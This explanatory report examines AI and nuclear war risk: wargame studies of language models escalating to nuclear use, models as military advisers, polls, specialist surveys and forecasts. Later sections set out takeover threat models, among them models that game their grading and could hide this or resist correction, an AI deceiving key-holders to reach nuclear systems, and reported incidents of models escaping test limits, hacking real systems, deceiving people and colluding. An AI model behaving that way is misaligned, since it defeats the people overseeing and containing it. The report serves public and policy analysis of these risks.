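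The games also leave out most of the reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In Touchent's game, a launch guarantees victory and has no drawbacks. One of GPT-5.2's Japanese explanations mentions the lack of drawbacks. In Payne's tournament, both sides lost forces in nuclear combat, but the score did not count dead civilians. A model that launches under such rules may just be playing the game well. But it might treat a real request the same way if an officer described the military situation and forgot to mention the civilians.

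Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and not mentioning a simulation. But the scenario did not look much like the real world, because it consisted of eight countries named after colors.

Touchent used a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. This suggests that the launch rates overstate how often models would choose a strike if a user asked them directly. But refusals are not a dependable safeguard. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models had instructions to act as advisers on nuclear decisions, with no mention of a game, and they refused only six times in about 380,000 answers.

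It is also unclear whether people would do better. Rivera and colleagues write that human players in similar war games tend to be more cautious. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options. None of the three 2026 studies included human players. The models should be compared with people playing the same game under rules that reward escalation, and those people might also use many simulated nuclear weapons. Comparing the models with Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 is unfair because those leaders and their families could have died.

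The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model would favor nuclear war in reality, but much better evidence that its advice can change with a deadline, a different language or an irrelevant sentence. The second finding is easier to apply outside a game, because real officers will also phrase the same question in different ways.

### Models that newer ones have replaced

Most of these results are for models that are no longer their makers' best. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 are several generations old. Sonnet 4.6 had already superseded Claude Sonnet 4 when Payne's paper appeared in February 2026. By December, newer models had also superseded GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

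Newer models may have different launch rates, and they may not be safer. Payne expected newer versions to behave differently. Older results still have some practical value because armed forces can take months to test and approve a new version, and may be using a model long after the public has switched to a newer one.

### Advice without launch authority

None of these experiments shows how a model could start a war by itself, since only people have launch authority. The usual reply is that a model could still influence those people.

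Elbaum and Panter, who are not alarmists, write that the American government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action, and the military used Claude in the war with Iran. Their example is a staff officer in Europe who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Rivera and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on such suggestions could in effect leave the model in charge.

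When a model serves as an adviser, its rare choice of all-out war may matter less than its milder tendencies. A commander would probably notice if the model recommended destroying a capital, but would find it much harder to notice that a list of five reasonable-looking options contains a nuclear threat and no concession. The benchmark's rates of 8% to 22% for nuclear threats are therefore more relevant to staff work than the launch rates in the board game.

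Inconsistent advice is a problem too, but staff can detect it. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to the same question. An officer who asks once has a 20% chance of getting that answer and no way of knowing that it is unusual. If the officer asks five times, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or 67%, and it will usually appear beside different answers. Rewording the question and changing the order of the options would reveal more. This would not help with a tendency that shows up in every answer, such as never suggesting a concession.

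The reply still lacks direct evidence that a model's leanings change people's decisions. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same crisis, letting a randomly chosen half consult a model, and comparing the two groups' decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of how people and models work together, and for tests of the complete systems that staff use, since added documents and instructions could change a model's advice. They also want experts to answer their 151 questions, which would show how often human experts recommend a nuclear threat.

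## What the public fears and what specialists expect

In February 2026 the New York Post covered Payne's simulated crises under a headline about "bloodthirsty AI models". AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the study got so much attention because it fitted a story that films have told since at least *The Invisible Boy* in 1957. Many Americans fear that AI will escape human control. Most nuclear specialists worry more about bad advice and rushed decisions. Some AI researchers expect an AI takeover, which might not involve nuclear weapons.

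### Three machines from the movies

In *WarGames* (1983), the American military puts a computer in charge of its missiles because too many officers failed to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager looking for new video games dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer shows NORAD's officers a false Soviet attack, then tries to find the launch code itself. Its goal is to win the game, not to harm anyone, and it stops when it finds that no player can win.

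In *The Terminator* (1984), the military also hands over its weapons to a defense network, called Skynet. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), explains that Skynet became self-aware and, when its operators tried to switch it off, fired missiles at Russia so that the Russian response would kill its enemies at home.

In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity breaks into one country's nuclear arsenal after another without anyone giving it access. Its goal is to wipe out humanity and survive the war in a protected data vault.

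The first two plots depend on taking people out of the launch chain, which no American government has done. The Entity has to defeat the codes, crews and separate networks of several countries, whose systems differ. The false attack in *WarGames* is the most realistic part of the three stories, since in 1979 and 1980 NORAD's computers showed attacks that did not exist. The danger in that film comes from a computer that pursues the wrong goal, which is closer to what AI researchers worry about than a machine that hates people.

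In the film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), the president has about 18 minutes to deal with a missile attack, and no rogue AI is involved. This scenario is much closer to what nuclear specialists fear.

### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and lethal force in several ways. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on a Gallup poll. The news site Our Today reported the result of a Reuters/Ipsos question about targets, and Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes the poll's sample. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) was conducted for a technology think tank, and ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The latest of these polls is the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

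| Poll and dates | Adults | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 25 April–5 May 2025 | 3,128 | Developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 13–18 August 2025 | 4,446 | Government use of AI to determine the target of a strike | 24% would allow it, 48% say never, 28% unsure |
| Morning Consult, 25 February 2026 | 1,976 | A human always making the final decision before any lethal force | 79% in favor |
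| ARI, 6–8 March 2026 | 2,200 | Requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill | 73% yes, 12% no, 15% unsure |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% support, 51% oppose |

Americans agree most that a person should approve an attack, with roughly three quarters or more in favor. Only about half object to AI that "selects" or "determines" targets, perhaps because those words could describe either a program like Maven, which suggests targets to an officer, or a drone that chooses its own.

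Small differences in wording can also make a poll result unreliable. ARI's pollsters asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, and 29% chose one of the "agree" answers, but only 12% of the same respondents opposed requiring human approval. The first was a yes-or-no question, but its answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Some people may have meant that they agreed with having a human decide, so the 29% figure is not very useful.

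The opposition is also conditional. In the Gallup poll, support for American AI weapons rose from 39% to 53% when people considered that other countries might be building them. In Morning Consult's survey, 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but 71% agreed that the United States should research and develop them even if it chose not to deploy them. Opinion also varies by age. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, the youngest adults opposed letting AI select targets by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%.

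Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) cites a poll in which only 8% had heard "a lot" about the use of AI in the war with Iran. Even the article mixes up some details, giving the same accuracy figures for Claude's selection of targets that the Brennan Center reports for Maven's recognition of tanks.

Americans express much more fear when polls ask broader questions about AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Politico poll that month, cited by Mother Jones, found that more than 60% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill us all. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten told the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, that keeping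 AI under human control should be a very or extremely important task for the government. One of them, a Minnesota truck driver, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

Even so, when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

People also fear nuclear war independently of AI. In a YouGov survey of 1,148 adult citizens in autumn 2025, 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. Only 11% thought the president should always be able to use nuclear weapons without approval from Congress, which is roughly the power he has now. None of these questions covered AI in a nuclear launch, so even combined, the answers don't show how many Americans expect AI to start a nuclear war.

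### What specialists would keep away from AI

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American national security practitioners more than 70 questions between April and July 2026. Most (87%) had worked in government or still did. Nearly all (96%) said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control the nuclear command and communications network (NC3). The military risk they ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions until human commanders could not keep up. On nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than a deliberate act by an enemy.

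The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, not at random, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the work. Specialists who find the subject overblown had less reason to spend 50 minutes on the questions. This selection could easily inflate the estimates of risk, but it is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 96%.

The reasoning behind such answers is clearer in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists. They were comfortable with AI that predicts when equipment needs maintenance, because people have time to check the result. They were uneasy about using AI for planning, targeting and advice to leaders, where there is little real data and there may be no time to check. Some also worried that a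 government might plan for the worst if it believed, even wrongly, that its enemy had automated its launches.

People who agree on human control disagree about what it should cover. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials, Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, discuss a promise they helped to shape. McGuire recalls that when he suggested in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. He still thinks the president must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. But he calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning. He also assumes that AI will probably be making many decisions after nuclear weapons have been launched.

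Vaddi describes a future in which the president approves one attack option and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their own targets. He says no American nuclear weapon works this way now. A government could build such a system and still truthfully say that a human had decided to use nuclear weapons, so the 96% may agree on less than it seems.

### The argument that people will start the war

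AI Frontiers' essay goes further than the workshop and calls the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons a distraction. Its main argument is that leaders reach the top because they trust their own judgment, and they would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone start a nuclear war. It adds that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, though a secret project would presumably not appear in published requests.

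The essay then gives three ways in which AI could make people more likely to start a war.

1. Arms racing. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads. Leaders may believe that having 16% of a rival's AI capability would leave them helpless, so each side spends more and feels less safe. They also can't count an enemy's AI as they can count ships or missiles, which makes exaggeration easy.
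2. Miscalculation. Fake images have already misled heads of state. Leaders may also be too confident in a weapon nobody has tested in a major war, as European governments were about railroads and fast-firing artillery in 1914.
3. Speed. Hypersonic glide weapons use AI-enabled controls to maneuver around sensors and defenses. The essay says this could cut a leader's time to decide from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten.

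This argument is convincing about a democratic leader who would have to publicly propose giving away the launch decision, but less so about advice from AI. The essay says leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, but Shanahan worries that AI will shape the judgment itself. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows that a frightened government may accept some automation.

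The warning about speed also needs a qualification. Glide weapons are launched on rockets, and American satellites can detect the heat almost at once. The weapons' maneuvering mainly hides where they are going, so a president might know about a launch early but not find out until late whether the weapon was headed for the United States.

### Researchers who expect a takeover

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In a takeover, AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. Christiano worries that training rewards a model for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to get high scores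 by any available means might hide what it is doing or resist correction if that raises its score.

Other people who build these systems share his concern. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention an open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies warned that development could outpace their ability to understand or control the results.

The AI Frontiers essay explains why leaders would refuse to hand over the launch decision, but Christiano is worried about systems that take power without anyone's permission. Such a takeover need not involve nuclear weapons. An AI that runs on data centers needs electricity, replacement chips and people to install them, and a nuclear war would destroy much of that. The AI would be safer persuading people to rely on it. In the security survey, 39% of respondents put humans gradually ceding control to AI among their top three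 threats to the United States.

It is hard to say how widely specialists share Christiano's view, because "high risk" does not specify a probability. The median practitioner in the survey put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. "Outside human control" could also mean anything from one program that nobody can switch off to the end of human government. Most respondents evidently did not mean mass death, since only 26% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and a majority put the risk of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%.

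### An AI that breaks into nuclear systems

The Entity breaks into systems, the one method that neither laws nor sensible presidents can rule out, because it doesn't depend on anyone giving the program authority. In the United States, the program would still have to forge a valid order, reach equipment on dedicated links and get people to turn keys. Deceiving those people would probably help it more than any amount of computing, because they can lawfully open the safes. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop took the idea of agents taking over seriously enough to discuss air gaps, which physically separate a network from others. One participant also pointed out that an AI that took over might prevent a launch.

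Even a successful break-in would probably not end humanity. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, considered nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They found nuclear extinction unlikely because people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the existing warheads and the resulting nuclear winter to kill everyone. An AI trying to cause extinction would also need to control physical systems, deceive people while it prepared, and keep running after its human maintainers were dead. However, a nuclear war that left survivors could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

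An AI intruder that can't launch anything could still be dangerous if it disrupted part of a country's nuclear communications during a crisis. The country would not know whether its rival had ordered the disruption, perhaps to prevent retaliation for a planned first strike. The Straits Times reports that this problem prompted the proposals that Sisson, of Brookings, and Jiang, of Fudan, published in September 2026. Sisson points out that an autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. Jiang describes a defensive program that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

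Besides a hotline, Jiang wants an explicit ban on AI that attacks nuclear command systems autonomously, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments mean the same thing by it. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. A hotline would also help only if both sides answered it. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military line. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

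Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents in July and August 2026 in which advanced models got past the limits on their tests and acted against real systems. One involved an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed three from its own cybersecurity tests. The incidents showed that models could carry out a hack from start to finish, deceive people and secretly cooperate with each other. The models seem to have been trying to do well on the tests, so they were more like the computer in *WarGames*, which was trying to win a game, than like Skynet, which set out to destroy humanity.

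Lack of motive is therefore no longer a strong reason to doubt the break-in scenario. A model can attack a system it was supposed to leave alone even if it has no goal outside its test, such as starting a war. The incidents also weaken the argument that companies can keep a capable model inside a test environment just by telling it where to stop.

They are much weaker evidence about access to nuclear forces. Nobody has reported that a model reached a nuclear network, and breaking into a company with an internet connection does not show that a model could cross an air gap or obtain a launch code. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also ask what instructions the models had, since a badly written test can make hacking look like part of the task. But a supposedly isolated network can be less isolated than its owners think, as Iran apparently found with its traffic cameras. The systems that feed information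 into nuclear command are more numerous and less isolated than the launch equipment, so they would be easier places to do harm.

### What the nuclear forecasts measure

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 specialists and 41 forecasters with strong records on other questions to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among specialists and 1% among forecasters.

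Both figures are lower than the 46% in YouGov's poll, but the questions were different. The 46% is the share of Americans who said a nuclear war involving the United States was likely. They gave no probabilities, and they could have been thinking of a war in which only one weapon was used. A war could also kill 10 million people without involving the United States.

None of this reveals how much of the danger comes from AI. The forecasters estimated the chance of the outcome, whatever the cause. If AI were responsible for one nuclear catastrophe in 100, its part of the 5% would be

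0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 0.05%. If it were responsible for half, its part would be 2.5%. The forecast would be 5% in both cases.

Responsibility is also hard to define. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 5% in a world without AI. AI then improves warning software, which prevents some accidents and lowers the chance by one percentage point, while bad advice from AI models raises it by one point. The overall risk would still be 5%, but AI would be a cause of one in five catastrophes.

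To measure AI's share of the nuclear risk, researchers would have to ask the same people for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe with and without particular uses of AI, such as software that merges warning data. The answers would still be judgments, since there is no record of nuclear wars to check them against. Subtracting one existing forecast from another would not give AI's share. The security practitioners used the same threshold of 10 million deaths when they estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe, but such a catastrophe could also be an engineered disease or a failure of the power supply. A nuclear war that started with a model's mistake would count in both forecasts, so adding them would count it twice.

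### Where the fears meet and where they part

The public and specialists both want a person to make the final decision, and both worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. Of the practitioners, 72% named misuse by adversaries as a top threat, more than named any other. On conventional weapons, specialists may be less strict than the public. 56% of them chose a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization from a list of possible red lines, while 79% of Americans told Morning Consult that a human should always decide. The different questions may explain some of that gap, but people who work with missile defense also know that a human can react too slowly to stop a missile.

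The public and specialists on nuclear command worry about different kinds of speed. In the Associated Press poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The specialists worry about situations in which an adviser has only four minutes to question a summary. Slower development would give them longer to test the software, but it would not give the adviser more time.

The public and specialists differ most on extinction. More than 60% of the public thought it at least moderately likely that AI would kill everyone, while most of the surveyed practitioners put the chance below 1%. The public may have been partly expressing a general dislike of AI companies, and the practitioners gave numerical estimates for a fixed period. But the gap is large, and Christiano's warning is a reason not to assume that all experts think the risk is low.

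Specialists disagree mainly about whether leaders will let AI influence them in a crisis and whether AI systems will pursue aims of their own. There is no direct evidence yet on the first question. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on the second, and it favors the people who were worried.

The disagreement affects what governments do first. AI Frontiers calls for them to limit hypersonic weapons and teach leaders what AI can and cannot do, and dismisses promises to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as symbolic. The Federation of American Scientists wants to bar AI from launch authority and have officials check whether a change in procedure could give a president the same extra time with less risk. Governments could easily promise that humans will decide while following either plan. But that promise would not stop a program that breaks into weapons systems. Preventing that depends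 more on whether AI companies can contain their own models than on what presidents promise.
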